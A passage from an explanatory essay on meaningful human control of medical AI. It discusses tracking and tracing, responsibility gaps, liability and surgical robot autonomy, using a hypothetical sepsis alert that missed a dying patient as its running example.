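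The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI should stay within it. This domain covers what the system ought to be used for as well as what it can do. A hammer can be used as a weapon, but it ought to be used to drive nails. For the sepsis alert, the hospital would write down which patients and wards the alert is for and state that staff may not delay an examination because there was no alert. The software would display "no score" instead of a low score when a required blood count is missing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that keeping the AI within the domain serves tracking, while writing the domain down serves tracing because it tells people what they are responsible for. They expect the domain's boundaries to stay blurred because people disagree about moral questions, so humans must decide when to depart from them.

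The people and the AI should also have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous if its driver believes the car is in control while its software treats the driver as in control. Similarly, the developers of the ward's alert assumed that a doctor would look at every worrying patient anyway, while the doctor assumed that the alert had already picked out the worrying ones. The hospital could require the screen to show when the software last calculated a score and which readings were missing. It could also require staff to record which patients they have examined, so that the software can flag the rest. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues link compatible representations to tracking. Such representations also help with the knowledge part of tracing, since the doctor learns what the lack of an alert is based on.

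A further property is that no one should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ability includes time and tools as well as skill, so a manager who has the final say over hiring but just signs off the software's recommendations has authority without the ability to use it well. The night doctor is responsible for every patient on her wards and has the authority to examine any of them, but she has no authority to change the threshold and has time to see only a few patients. The hospital would have to give her more help or accept responsibility itself for the patients who wait.

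This property seems to serve both tracking and tracing, though Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not say which condition it serves. A doctor who can act on her own judgement makes the system more responsive to the reasons for treating a patient, as tracking requires. The property also matters for the accountability part of tracing, because it is hardly legitimate to blame someone for what she had no power to change.

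The remaining property serves tracing directly. It requires explicit links between what the AI does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system must know at the time that she is responsible for it (the forward link). After any outcome, others must be able to readily identify the decisions that led to it (the backward link). In the hospital, whoever sets the alert threshold would record the date, the evidence and the number of missed cases she considers acceptable. After the death, the managers could then tell the family why there was no alert and who set the threshold.

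Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original 2018 condition, which required only that a suitable person exist, not that others be able to find her. They hold that tracing fails without an identifiable link, even if everyone involved decided responsibly and knew what was at stake. They also extend the moral awareness requirement from at least one person to everyone who makes morally significant decisions about the system, so the developer's head of safety could not meet it on everyone's behalf.

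Such links are hard to establish when many people and devices contribute to one result. A complete log of everything that led to the missing alert could be too long for anyone to use. Logging each decision also does not ensure that anyone thought about it. The doctor who signs 1,920 times a night would leave a perfect backward link to her own name but no forward link, because she would have no time to consider what she was signing.

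## What control settles about who is responsible

Records that link the missing alert to whoever set the threshold would tell the family whom to ask about it. The family would still not know whether that person is to blame or what she owes them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is really four problems, because AI can threaten four kinds of responsibility:

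- Culpability: a person deserves blame for wrongdoing because of what she intended, knew or controlled.
- Moral accountability: a person has a duty, in some circumstances, to explain her reasons and actions to others.
- Public accountability: people who act for a public body have a duty to explain their actions to a public forum.
- Active responsibility: a person has a duty to promote goals and values that society shares, which includes preventing harm.

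Culpability and both kinds of accountability concern what has already happened. Active responsibility concerns what people should do beforehand.

### Four gaps on one ward

A culpability gap arises when a harm was avoidable but everyone involved has a good excuse. Matthias's argument is about this gap, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created it. Bureaucracies and companies have long had a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems to be at fault. AI involves more people and makes the outcome harder to foresee, so more of them have an excuse. In the sepsis case, the developer may not have known how the wards used the alert, the manager had no local figures, and the doctor did not know the miss rate. If all these excuses are good, nobody is culpable for the death. People who expect to be excused have less incentive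 to take care, and the family may look for a scapegoat.

Tracking widens the search for who is responsible to include those whose aims shaped the system's behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply it to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a car that Uber was testing in automated mode killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. But Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the state's authorities had allowed the tests to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the authorities both bear some culpability, at least at first sight. Similarly, if the hospital bought the alert so that one doctor could cover several wards, the managers' aim helped determine who waited that night.

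This is a reason to investigate the managers but, as Veluwenkamp's objection implies, it does not prove that they are responsible. Investigators then have to use tracing to establish whether the managers knew enough and could have prevented the harm.

Moral accountability is less threatening than blame. Friends ask each other why they were late or why they turned down a job, often just to understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value the ability to answer such questions because it is part of being able to reflect on one's actions. Expecting to have to explain themselves also makes people more careful. Their example of a gap in moral accountability is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because an opaque system produced it.

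The night doctor has a similar problem when the family asks why nobody examined the patient. She can say that there was no alert, but not why the score was low. Tracing requires her to understand the system well enough to explain her own decision, which is easier than explaining the score. If she had known the miss rate, she could have explained her decision, even if the family found the explanation terrible. She could have said that, because she had several wards to cover, she relied on an alert that misses four cases in ten.

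Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that explainable AI is neither necessary nor sufficient to close the responsibility gaps. Specialists might be able to reconstruct how a system produced a score weeks later, too late to help anyone on the ward.

If the hospital is public, its managers also owe an explanation to a body such as a health committee. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use Mark Bovens's definition of public accountability, in which a forum can question an actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. They describe how software shifts discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work is harder to scrutinise. Choosing the alert threshold means deciding which patients get early attention. If the developer chose it and treats the reasons as a trade secret, the committee can question the managers but will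 learn little. Tracing requires the managers themselves to be able and motivated to explain how the system works. The hospital could secure this by buying only software whose local miss rates it is allowed to publish.

A gap in active responsibility can exist even when nobody dies. Someone may not realise she has an obligation, like a developer who thinks her only job is to make the model accurate. Or she may know her obligation but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, like a doctor who knows she should examine feverish patients but has never practised doing so when the screen is reassuring. *An absurdist ethics of AI* (Kruizinga, Zwart and Frissen, 2025) describes the same gap between the designers of a public system and the officials who use it. The designers leave it to the officials to judge whether the system is safe, while the officials trust the designers as the experts.

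Tracking helps here because designers and managers must ask whose reasons the system should serve and where those reasons conflict. Tracing requires that each person have the knowledge, opportunity and motivation to do her part. The developer needs to learn that she has a duty, while the doctor needs time and practice.

Closing one gap can leave another open. A manager could accept the blame and resign without being able to tell the family what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave it to later research to determine how far meaningful human control closes each gap in practice.

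### One doctor, three verdicts

Even for a single clinician, control can bear on responsibility in different ways. Hille and colleagues find three relations in the health literature:

- Condition: a clinician is responsible for an outcome only if she had meaningful human control over the process that led to it.
- Prior duty: a clinician is responsible for making sure that there is such control in the first place.
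- Defence: a clinician can rebut a charge by showing that she carefully carried out her duties of control.

In their work on surgical robots, Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues say that a surgeon might be responsible for damage done by an autonomous robot if she failed in her duty to control it properly, but not if she can show that she did everything her role required.

Suppose the hospital gives its night doctors three duties: to attend an introduction to the alert, to open the list of scores every four hours, and to examine every patient with an alert. The night doctor did all three. The introduction did not cover the miss rate, and she never asked about it, although she had already seen two patients develop sepsis without an alert.

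If control is a condition of responsibility, she is not responsible for the death, because she did not know how little a missing alert meant. If she had a prior duty to secure control, she is responsible for failing to meet it, because the two earlier cases gave her reason to ask. If compliance is a defence, she is cleared, because she did everything the hospital required.

The condition and the prior duty conflict only if one looks at that night alone. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as it does for the drunk driver. If the doctor could have foreseen that failing to ask would put patients at risk, she may share responsibility for the death as well as for her own ignorance.

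The condition and the defence both clear the doctor of responsibility, the condition because there was no control and the defence because she exercised control properly. The difference matters to everyone else. If there was no control, the managers have to explain why, but if they accept her defence, they can treat the death as an accident that happened despite proper control.

The defence therefore depends on how good the list of duties is. This hospital's list did not require anyone to tell the doctors how many cases the alert misses. A list that omits such duties would protect the doctor, which may be fair, but it should not protect the managers who wrote it.

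Hille and colleagues point out that using a system in a particular setting can be irresponsible even if the system is under meaningful human control. They warn of a "labelling gap", in which people treat the label of meaningful human control as a moral or legal justification for using the system. A hospital might fully understand an alert, assign someone to answer for it, and still be wrong to use it on a ward with too few staff to respond.

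### Moral responsibility and legal liability

A court and a moral judge may reach different verdicts on the same facts. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) note that the idea of control appears in tax, corporate, criminal and international law, where it serves different aims. For the sepsis case, the important contrast is between negligence and strict liability.

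In a negligence claim, the family generally has to show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard of reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, the family does not have to show that anyone was careless, but in a product claim it usually has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Suppose a software fault removed the patient's pulse from the calculation, even though the developer had tested the product as carefully as anyone could expect. Under strict liability, the developer may have to pay although nobody there is morally to blame. Now suppose the doctor saw that the patient was seriously ill and ignored him out of laziness, but he would have died whatever she did. She deserves blame, but a negligence claim for the death would probably fail because her carelessness did not cause it.

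Liability also fails to cover some faults that are small or happen to cause no harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of pollution, where it may make little sense to hold each person legally liable for a tiny share, although one can blame people for contributing. They add that a liability scheme does not cover risky conduct if no harm can be proved. If the patient had recovered by himself, the family would have had no claim for his death, but the hospital would have been just as badly prepared for the next patient.

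For this reason they warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules can solve the problem on their own. A fund that pays victims without proof of fault would not make anyone explain the death, and a rich company may absorb the cost of liability. That is no reason to refuse families the money, and such a fund could protect the night doctor, because the family would not have to prove her negligent to be paid. The hospital would still need a separate inquiry into what went wrong.

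Negligence depends on what counts as reasonable care, and the software may change that standard. If night doctors everywhere come to treat a missing alert as a sign of low risk, the night doctor can say she did what her colleagues do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that courts have been moving away from relying only on professional opinion in malpractice cases, because that opinion can be too conservative or reflect the profession's own interests. A court could therefore find the practice unreasonable even if it is common.

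But judges and the public may also get used to the technology. Kruizinga and colleagues describe a dilemma in which people judge a technology either before they know its effects or after it has influenced the norms they judge it by. Before it installs the alert, the hospital could reduce this risk by writing down when a doctor must examine a patient regardless of the score.

Beck, Gerndt and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making*, consider how to distribute legal responsibility when AI supports a medical decision. They think the people involved may need to be responsible, and to feel responsible, so that standards do not fall. But they reject holding an individual responsible where this would be "normatively inadequate", especially if that person does not fully understand how the machine produced its suggestion or how good its training data were.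 Hospitals and developers should first arrange the shared decision so that it is acceptable to hold the human in the loop responsible.

This rightly puts understanding before responsibility. A hospital that names a responsible doctor first and leaves her to find out about the software later makes her liable without giving her control. But "fully understand", taken literally, would excuse every doctor who uses machine learning, including one who knew that an alert was unreliable and ignored the patient anyway. The tracing condition more plausibly requires a doctor to understand enough to judge when she can rely on the system.

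The European Union's AI Act requires oversight, which makes it urgent to settle who is responsible. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti and Giorgetti doubt that the physicians who carry out this oversight should always bear full responsibility and liability, particularly if they only review outputs and have no real control.

Verdicchio and Perin offer a general test that seems to help. We are justified in attributing responsibility to someone if we can assume, unless there is proof otherwise, that she has normal abilities and acted in normal circumstances. But "normal" needs care, because a hospital where one doctor covers several wards every night could describe that arrangement as normal.

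### Whether there is a gap at all

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. Medicine supplies good evidence for this view, because hospitals do not need a new kind of responsibility for each new drug. Nobody can predict which patient will have a fatal reaction, but hospitals already investigate such deaths, explain them to families, change their procedures and sometimes discipline staff.

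Some of the disagreement is about responsibility in general. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate repeats older disputes, especially about how much weight to give reactive attitudes such as resentment. If holding someone responsible is mainly a matter of such attitudes and how people respond to them, the practice may adapt to AI quite easily. But if it is fair to hold someone responsible only when that person meets fixed conditions of knowledge and control, adapting the practice does not help unless someone meets those conditions.

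The two sides may also be talking about different things. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". On a natural reading, the family faces an epistemic gap if someone is responsible but they can't find out who. Control is misaligned if the developer can change the threshold but the clinicians, who should be able to, can't. Both problems would remain even if Tigard is right that someone is always responsible.

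Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "deflationists" for people who think the gap is neither new nor a real problem, and reply mainly to Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Simpson and Müller admit that AI may create some gaps in culpability but compare them to those left by bridges and buildings. A bridge can collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what precautions are reasonable for AI. Many people influence how an AI system behaves, so the usual assumption that one party has exclusive control of the product may not hold. The system's designers may also be unable to tell that it treats some patients unfairly.

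The answer works against anyone who thinks that nothing needs to change. It works less well against Tigard, because standards that are unsettled today can become settled through practice, as he expects. This should not be very difficult for a sepsis alert, since a hospital can measure how many cases the alert misses. It is harder for software whose errors nobody has learned to count. But Tigard's view does not ensure that the practice works well in the meantime, since existing practices include inquiries that end once they have found a doctor who failed to examine a patient.

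### Gaps that may be worth accepting

John Danaher, also a philosopher, thinks people should welcome some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic, because every option involves a serious moral loss and the person who chooses has to live with it. Handing such a choice to a machine can relieve people of this burden, but only if they accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result. For example, a doctor with one intensive care bed and two patients who need it may suffer for years over her decision. If a system allocated the bed, she would not have to choose.

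Another argument concerns safety. Suppose that late treatment of sepsis kills 20 patients a year at a hospital, and someone is to blame for ten of these deaths. A new system would reduce the deaths to 12, but nobody would be to blame for any of them. Few people would refuse the system and let eight more patients die each year just to have someone to blame. Abbink and colleagues, who edited a handbook on meaningful human control, warn against overrating control, noting that giving AI more independence can improve safety and need not create responsibility gaps.

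Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that a simple count of deaths ignores individual rights and the fair distribution of risk. For example, the 12 deaths might all be among patients whose illness the system detects poorly. Simpson and Müller can answer this because they require a technology both to reduce total risk and to minimise the risk to each person involved. They would accept the remaining failures if the tolerance for them were "as low as technologically feasible".

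The two sides are now fairly close, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. Their remaining objection is that "technologically feasible" sounds like a question for engineers, who may honestly believe they have done everything anyone could expect when the public would disagree. This is a good objection, because whether a hospital can tolerate 12 deaths depends partly on what it would cost to prevent some of them by hiring another night doctor, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

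Accepting a gap in culpability does not mean accepting the other gaps. Even if nobody is to blame for the 12 deaths, someone should be able to explain them to the families, and someone should be trying to reduce the number. In the intensive care bed case, the doctor's relief would be real, but people would still have chosen the rule the system uses to decide. Danaher's proposal would move much of the responsibility to those people. They may find it easier to bear because they don't know the patients, and this could also make them less careful.

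Preventing harm does not require finding a culprit either. Verdicchio and Perin propose "preventive law" for AI systems. Authorities would first verify that a system has caused, is about to cause or could cause damage that warrants intervention, and then judge the objective risk. They could suspend or reprogram the system, or prohibit its use, without treating it as a moral agent. The people who determined how it operates would keep their duties and responsibilities. A hospital could likewise switch off a dangerous alert based on evidence of its errors and investigate who was to blame later.

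### Blame for the person nearest the patient

Another objection is that demanding a responsible human makes things worse for the people with least power. M. C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a hospital has to name a person for every decision, the simplest choice is the clinician on duty. She is the last person to act before the harm and the easiest for the family to identify, but she probably has the least influence over the product or the rota. Meaningful human control could then serve to protect developers and managers.

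The framework's tracing condition invites this. It asks for at least one suitable person, and a hospital may take that as permission to name one and stop looking. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, who argue that both clinicians and patients must have meaningful control over medical AI, recognise a related danger. When doctors lose power over the final decision, they may be less able to take moral or even legal responsibility for it, justify it to patients, or live up to their professional standards. As the opioid score example showed, a doctor can formally have the final say and still feel unable to use it.

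Supporters of the framework can reply that blaming a powerless clinician violates the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that tracing should prevent both scapegoating, which is blaming people who lacked a fair capacity to avoid wrongdoing, and impunity for avoidable accidents. A doctor who lacked the time or information to act differently does not meet the condition, so the hospital has to look for someone who does or admit that there is a responsibility gap.

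This is a correct interpretation of the condition, but in practice much depends on who has to prove what. The hospital holds the training records and the rota. It can produce a certificate showing that the doctor completed the introduction to the alert, and she may find it hard to prove that the introduction was useless. It would be fairer to require the hospital to show that she had adequate information, time and authority before it names her as the responsible person. This would also fit the word "demonstrably" in the tracking condition.

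Recent work on healthcare looks for fairer ways to assign responsibility. Wiliński and Ranisch, in *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, address cases where it would not be just or fair to hold medical staff responsible, and call for a normatively grounded way of assigning responsibility. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose "shared responsibilization" for opaque systems. Sharing responsibility fits the socio-technical view of control, since Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe control as spread across developers, managers, doctors and patients.

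But sharing responsibility can bring back the problem of many hands if everyone is responsible for the death in general without being responsible for any particular part of it. Applying the tracing condition to each important decision would avoid this, because each person would answer for a definite share. Whoever draws up the rota would answer for the number of wards per doctor, and the night doctor only for how she used the time she had.

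## How the concept was taken into healthcare

In their 2018 paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mentioned medicine only in a few brief comparisons. In the last part, they began to explore what their account implies outside the military, but their main example was the self-driving car. Other writers had to work out what control over a surgical robot or a risk score should consist of. Hille and colleagues date the discussion in health from 2016, two years before Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published their definition.

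### What differs between weapons and medicine

A weapon is meant to harm its target, whereas treatment is meant to benefit the patient. In the weapons debate, one person controls the system and another, who has no say, needs protection from it. A patient can refuse treatment, and two patients with the same illness may reasonably want different things. One man with a slow-growing tumour may want it removed, while another with the same tumour may prefer regular checks to the risks of surgery. Hille and colleagues regard this role for the patient's wishes as an important contrast with weapons. Even a doctor with complete control over a system could use it to give a patient something he doesn't want.

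Inaction is also a less safe default in medicine than in weapons use. Article 36 wanted a human to start each attack by a positive act, which makes holding fire the default. That protects the possible victims, except in air defence, where holding fire can let a missile through. In a hospital, failing to act can be as harmful as acting wrongly. The sepsis patient died after a delay that nobody had ordered, so a rule that no treatment may begin without human approval would not have saved him, and in other cases it could cause such a delay.

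Medicine also has its own rules about evidence, consent and liability, and bodies that deal with harm. War has laws too, and the campaigners relied on them, but patients can complain, sue or find another doctor, which people in a target area cannot do. According to Hille and colleagues, medical institutions already define a minimum of control that clinicians, patients and relatives can claim as a right. Anyone introducing an AI system therefore has to ask whether it takes away control that people already had.

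### Surgical robots

How much a surgeon must do to stay in control depends on what the robot does by itself. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, examined this with a scale of autonomy that other researchers had published in 2017. They applied the idea of meaningful human control to the first four of its six levels:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon must be able to do |
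| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Reproduces her hand movements, scaled down and without tremor | Check that the result matches her intention |
| 1 | Guides or restricts her movements | Override the correction |
| 2 | Carries out a task she has selected | Monitor it hands-free and interrupt it |
| 3 | Generates a plan for the task | Understand the options and approve one in time |

Ficuciello and colleagues set aside levels 4 and 5 as speculative. At level 4 a robot would perform a whole operation under supervision, and at level 5 without any. Even levels 1 to 3 were uncommon at the time. In *Concepts and Trends in Autonomy for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Fiorini, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) described the more than 4,000 surgical robots then in daily use as telerobots that skilled surgeons fully control.

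Ficuciello and colleagues use the word "meaningful" to exclude arrangements in which the surgeon's control is only a "perfunctory validation" of what the robot does. She needs enough time and information to form a judgement and act on it. At level 0 the design ensures this, because the robot moves only when she does. From level 1 upwards the robot can work against her intentions, for example by resisting when she steers an instrument towards a forbidden region. She knows why it is resisting if she marked the region herself before the operation, but a boundary set by machine learning may be wrong, so she has to check it more often.

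Two robots at the same level of autonomy can also need different amounts of attention. ROBODOC mills the thigh bone for a hip replacement, following a plan made from scans taken before the operation. STAR, a research robot, has stitched together the severed intestine of an anaesthetised pig, and by several measures it did so better than expert surgeons. Both robots are at level 2, but bone keeps its shape, while the intestine moves with breathing and blood flow. The surgeon supervising STAR therefore has to watch for more unexpected changes and judge whether the robot is adapting to them properly. Ficuciello and colleagues conclude that how much control is enough depends on where in the body a robot works and how it acquired its skill, as well as on its level of autonomy.

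This leads to a problem in microsurgery, where surgeons join vessels and nerves so small that the work is at the limit of human dexterity. Few surgeons can do it, and one reason to automate it is to let less experienced surgeons offer it to more patients. But if only the most experienced surgeons can tell when the robot is going wrong, only they can supervise it, and automation doesn't widen access. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could solve the problem. Training might teach a less experienced surgeon to recognise a bad join, since people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves, but she would still need someone who could finish the operation by hand if she stopped the robot.

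At level 3, the surgeon has to compare the robot's proposed strategies and understand the reasons for them. CyberKnife, a radiotherapy robot, already generates treatment plans for a surgeon to review and approve. So far, robots have learned strategies from human surgeons. If they later learn from strategies devised by robots and from patient results, their proposals may become harder to follow. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots may need software that explains their proposals.

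Ficuciello and colleagues think that patients, who also have a decision to make, may need to know when the surgeon can override the robot, especially while there are no reliable figures on how often it fails. A surgeon who can't answer a patient's technical questions can bring in an engineer.

They also argue that human control may sometimes have to yield to the patient's good. Where a robot can plan and act faster than a person, it might start by default and leave the surgeon a short time to veto its plan. Even a veto might take too long in some emergencies, such as severe bleeding from an aneurysm (a weakened, bulging section of an artery), where a robot might stabilise the patient sooner than a surgeon could. For such cases they propose a new level between 3 and 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", in which the robot chooses and carries out a strategy for a limited task without anyone's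 approval. No robot had this kind of autonomy when they wrote. In a later chapter, *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) again point to possible tensions between preserving control and benefiting the patient in microsurgery and emergency surgery.

Ficuciello and colleagues describe the emergency case as giving up meaningful human control, but this need not be true under the 2018 definition. The robot could satisfy both tracking and tracing even though no one approves its actions at the time. This would require that the hospital has tested it on this kind of bleeding, and that senior surgeons have decided in advance when it may act, understand its limits and accept responsibility for that decision. The disagreement resembles the one between Roorda and Asaro about whether a sound targeting procedure can replace a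 human decision for each attack. Prior authorisation works less well for unusual patients. For example, a patient who has refused this kind of intervention is protected only if the robot cannot start without checking for a refusal.

### Decision support, patients' data and the clinician's authority

When software only gives advice, the doctor has no movement to override, and it is harder to say what her control consists of. Braun, Hummel and colleagues (2020), in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, begin with how software changes relations between the people in a clinic. The software can be an ordinary tool like a stethoscope, a more integrated and partly independent participant, or a fully automated system. They point out that the doctor was never deciding alone, because in shared decision-making she and the patient exchange views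 and decide together.

One proposal for what meaningful human control could mean for decision support describes the concept as attractive but somewhat fuzzy. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio identify three parts in this proposal. The legal part is that there should be a human in the loop who can be held accountable. The second part concerns patients' data, and the third concerns the clinician's authority to decide when to follow the system.

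The legal part is the least distinctive. An accountable human in the loop may have no real control, as the case of the doctor with 1,920 signatures showed. Hille and colleagues also cite Braun and his co-authors for the idea that validation and certification can help make control possible. That idea is more useful to the night doctor because it gives duties to people who had time to examine the software.

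Braun and colleagues want patients to be "comanagers" of the data on which these systems depend, a role that nobody in a weapon's target area has. But controlling one's data is different from controlling what a system does. A patient who withdraws her records from the sepsis software's training data decides how others may use information about her, which may matter to her a great deal. Her decision doesn't affect whether the software will miss her own infection. If many patients like her withdraw their records, the software may even become less accurate for that group.

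When people expect a great deal from a system, a doctor may find it hard to refuse to use it or to depart from its advice. Braun and colleagues ask whether this pressure undercuts meaningful human control. They answer that it depends partly on how strong the evidence is that relying on the system, in the particular context, meets the patient's need better than the alternatives. Even with strong evidence, people, particularly the clinician and the patient, still have to deliberate about the remaining risks and uncertainties.

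Suppose software recommends chemotherapy for a frail patient whose oncologist would have advised against it. In trials, patients lived longer when their doctors followed the software, but few of those patients were frail. The oncologist tells the patient this, they discuss what the side effects would mean for her, and they decide to go ahead. The oncologist was under pressure from the trial evidence, but she responded to it as a reason, and on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, responding to reasons is part of control. If she had agreed only because the hospital investigates doctors who depart from the software, she would have been responding to a threat unrelated to the patient's needs.

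This approach suits decisions that leave time for a conversation, but not a sepsis alert that calculates a new score for every patient every 15 minutes. No doctor can discuss the risk that remains after each low score with the patient, who may be asleep. For such systems, people would have to deliberate beforehand. For example, a committee that includes patients could set the alert threshold on behalf of the patients being monitored, who would not take part in the decision themselves.

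### What 42 documents meant by control

Hille and colleagues carried out a systematic review to find out how far others had got with the concept. They searched five databases for texts published up to 27 September 2021 that used the exact phrase "meaningful human control" in connection with health. The search found 583 records, of which 39 were relevant. Three more came from an earlier collection of 84 ethics guidelines for AI. More than 80% of the final 42 had appeared in 2019 or later. The researchers then coded the 168 passages that mentioned the concept for details such as its purpose, its conditions and the people involved.

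Most of the 168 passages contained little detail about meaningful human control. In 124 of them, the author gave no purpose for it, and in 146 the author did not clearly indicate when control should take place. The concept took up only one or two paragraphs in 28 of the 42 documents. The researchers coded 59 passages as endorsing it as a guiding principle and only six as critical. In one of the six, Ficuciello and colleagues suggested that it may have to yield in emergencies.

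Only eight documents mentioned tracking and tracing, although Hille and colleagues report that everyone who discussed the conditions of control treated them as central. Writers referred almost as often to "informedness", which they understood mainly as what a patient must know to consent, and which has no counterpart in the weapons debate. Writers gave compliance with ethical or legal norms as the purpose of control about as often (23 times) as the attribution of responsibility (22 times). This division roughly resembles the one Horowitz and Scharre had found among writers on weapons.

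The passages were very uneven about who does what:

| Role | People or bodies coded most often |
| --- | --- |
| Making control possible | Designers (19), legislators (6), researchers (4) |
| Exercising control | Clinicians (25), patients (5), designers (4) |
| Checking whether there was control | Executive authorities (2) |

Patients appeared as controllers a fifth as often as clinicians, even though their consent and preferences are among the main things that distinguish medicine from war. Hardly anyone had asked who should check whether control exists. Of the two references to an executive authority, one concerned autonomous weapons and the other the regulation of automated systems in general.

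These figures describe how authors used the phrase "meaningful human control." The review would miss anyone who wrote about the same problems using the term "human oversight," and its search ended before much of the work on medicine that cites the 2018 definition. It therefore shows that the phrase had spread faster than agreement on its meaning, but not how much control clinicians had. Hille and colleagues name two exceptions to the general vagueness, which are the work on surgical robots by Ficuciello and colleagues and a study of triage by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues.

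### Enabling, enacting and evaluating control

Hille and colleagues respond by dividing control into three strands of action. Enabling control means putting in place what people need to have control. Enacting control means exercising it while the system is in use. Evaluating control means checking whether people had it and whether it served its purpose. They compare these to planning, carrying out and evaluating a policy, but stress that the strands are not sequential steps, since what evaluators learn should change how people enable and enact control.

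Enabling would begin before the hospital switches on its sepsis alert. The managers and clinicians would define the alert's purpose, have the developer test it on the hospital's own records, and plan the night rota on the assumption that it will miss some cases.

The people on the ward would enact control. The doctor would decide whom to examine, and the nurse could call the doctor about any patient, whatever the score. A patient or relative could also ask for an examination. Hille and colleagues ask whether patients and relatives could have more controlling functions, but leave the question open.

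The hospital would need evaluators who had no part in buying the software. They would have to look back at everyone who developed sepsis, because looking only at patients with alerts would leave out the missed cases. Suppose 50 patients developed sepsis in a month, 20 of them without an alert, and in 12 of those 20 cases a nurse had recorded a concern but no doctor came for over an hour. Lowering the alert threshold might catch some of these 12, but the staff had already noticed them. The ward needs more doctors at night, or nurses need a faster way to get help. If nobody had noticed any of the 20, the hospital would have more reason to retune or replace the alert.

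Separating the strands shows where control broke down. The nurses were trying to enact it, but the hospital had not enabled them to. Every ward had a human in the loop, so a committee that checked only for that would have missed the problem.

### The theoretical gap and the labelling gap

Hille and colleagues warn that people treat meaningful human control in health as a settled idea when it still needs interpretation, a problem they call the theoretical gap. They think this is more of a problem in medicine than in the weapons debate, because medical decisions involve more kinds of people with different moral and legal claims. Citing ethical principles does not close the gap unless someone explains how the principles apply in the given setting. For instance, an author who writes that radiologists must keep meaningful human control over software that reads scans has not said whether they must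 look at every scan before seeing the software's result.

The other warning concerns the labelling gap, where the label is treated as a justification. Hille, Hummel and Braun warn of "MHC-washing" in *Outgrowing the infancy?*, their summary of the review for a medical ethics blog. The term is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company advertises environmental virtues it does not have.

That comparison covers only part of the problem, because the label can mislead even when it is true. Suppose an outpatient clinic uses software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and books a second patient into the same slot. The staff understand the software, a manager is responsible for it, and it reduces wasted appointments, as the clinic intended. But the patients it flags often depend on unreliable buses, and when they do come, they have to share the slot and wait. The clinic could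 truthfully say that the software is under human control, but double-booking these patients might still be unfair.

The two gaps can make each other worse. If nobody has specified what "meaningful human control" requires, a developer can claim it for almost any product with a button for dismissing its advice, and the claim is hard to disprove. Closing the theoretical gap would let others test the claim, but it would not help with the double-booking software, where the claim is true.

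### Can these accounts tell whether control is present?

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio find Braun and colleagues' earlier proposal too general, with no concrete guidance on how to assess whether clinicians have meaningful control of a system in a particular use. They agree with Hille and colleagues' review that patients should have control too, but object that it does not specify what conditions would secure control, and so also provides no way to decide whether there is control in a given case.

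Pozzi and Santoni de Sio prefer the 2018 definition for two reasons. First, developers can take tracking and tracing into account from the start, so that responsibility is not "merely an afterthought". Second, tracking refers to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so designers have to ask whose reasons those are. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio then apply the definition to NarxCare, the opioid risk score.

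The criticism of the three strands is fair, because one could identify who enables, enacts and evaluates control over the sepsis alert without learning whether anyone had control on the night the patient died. It would be a stronger objection to a theory than to a review, though, since Hille and colleagues mainly set out to report what others had written, and they say themselves that there is no robust concept of meaningful human control for health.

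The criticism seems too strong when applied to Braun and colleagues, because their requirement that people deliberate about the remaining risks can give a definite answer. Nobody at the hospital had discussed what the missed cases would mean for patients, so by that standard there was no meaningful human control over the alert. However, their account lacks a test of the system's own behaviour. A doctor and patient might carefully discuss a recommendation that the software would have given to anyone of the patient's age. Checking for tracking would reveal this, because one can change other relevant facts about the patient and see whether the recommendation changes.

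The 2018 definition is therefore the better test, but it does not decide every case either. It identifies which facts count against control, such as a recommendation that never varies or nobody knowing the miss rate. It does not specify how responsive a system has to be, or how well someone has to understand it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call their account highly context-dependent. Ficuciello and colleagues come closest to a usable standard for surgeons, because they ask what a surgeon has to notice and do with a specific robot in a specific part of the body.

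### Control grounded in the purpose of medicine

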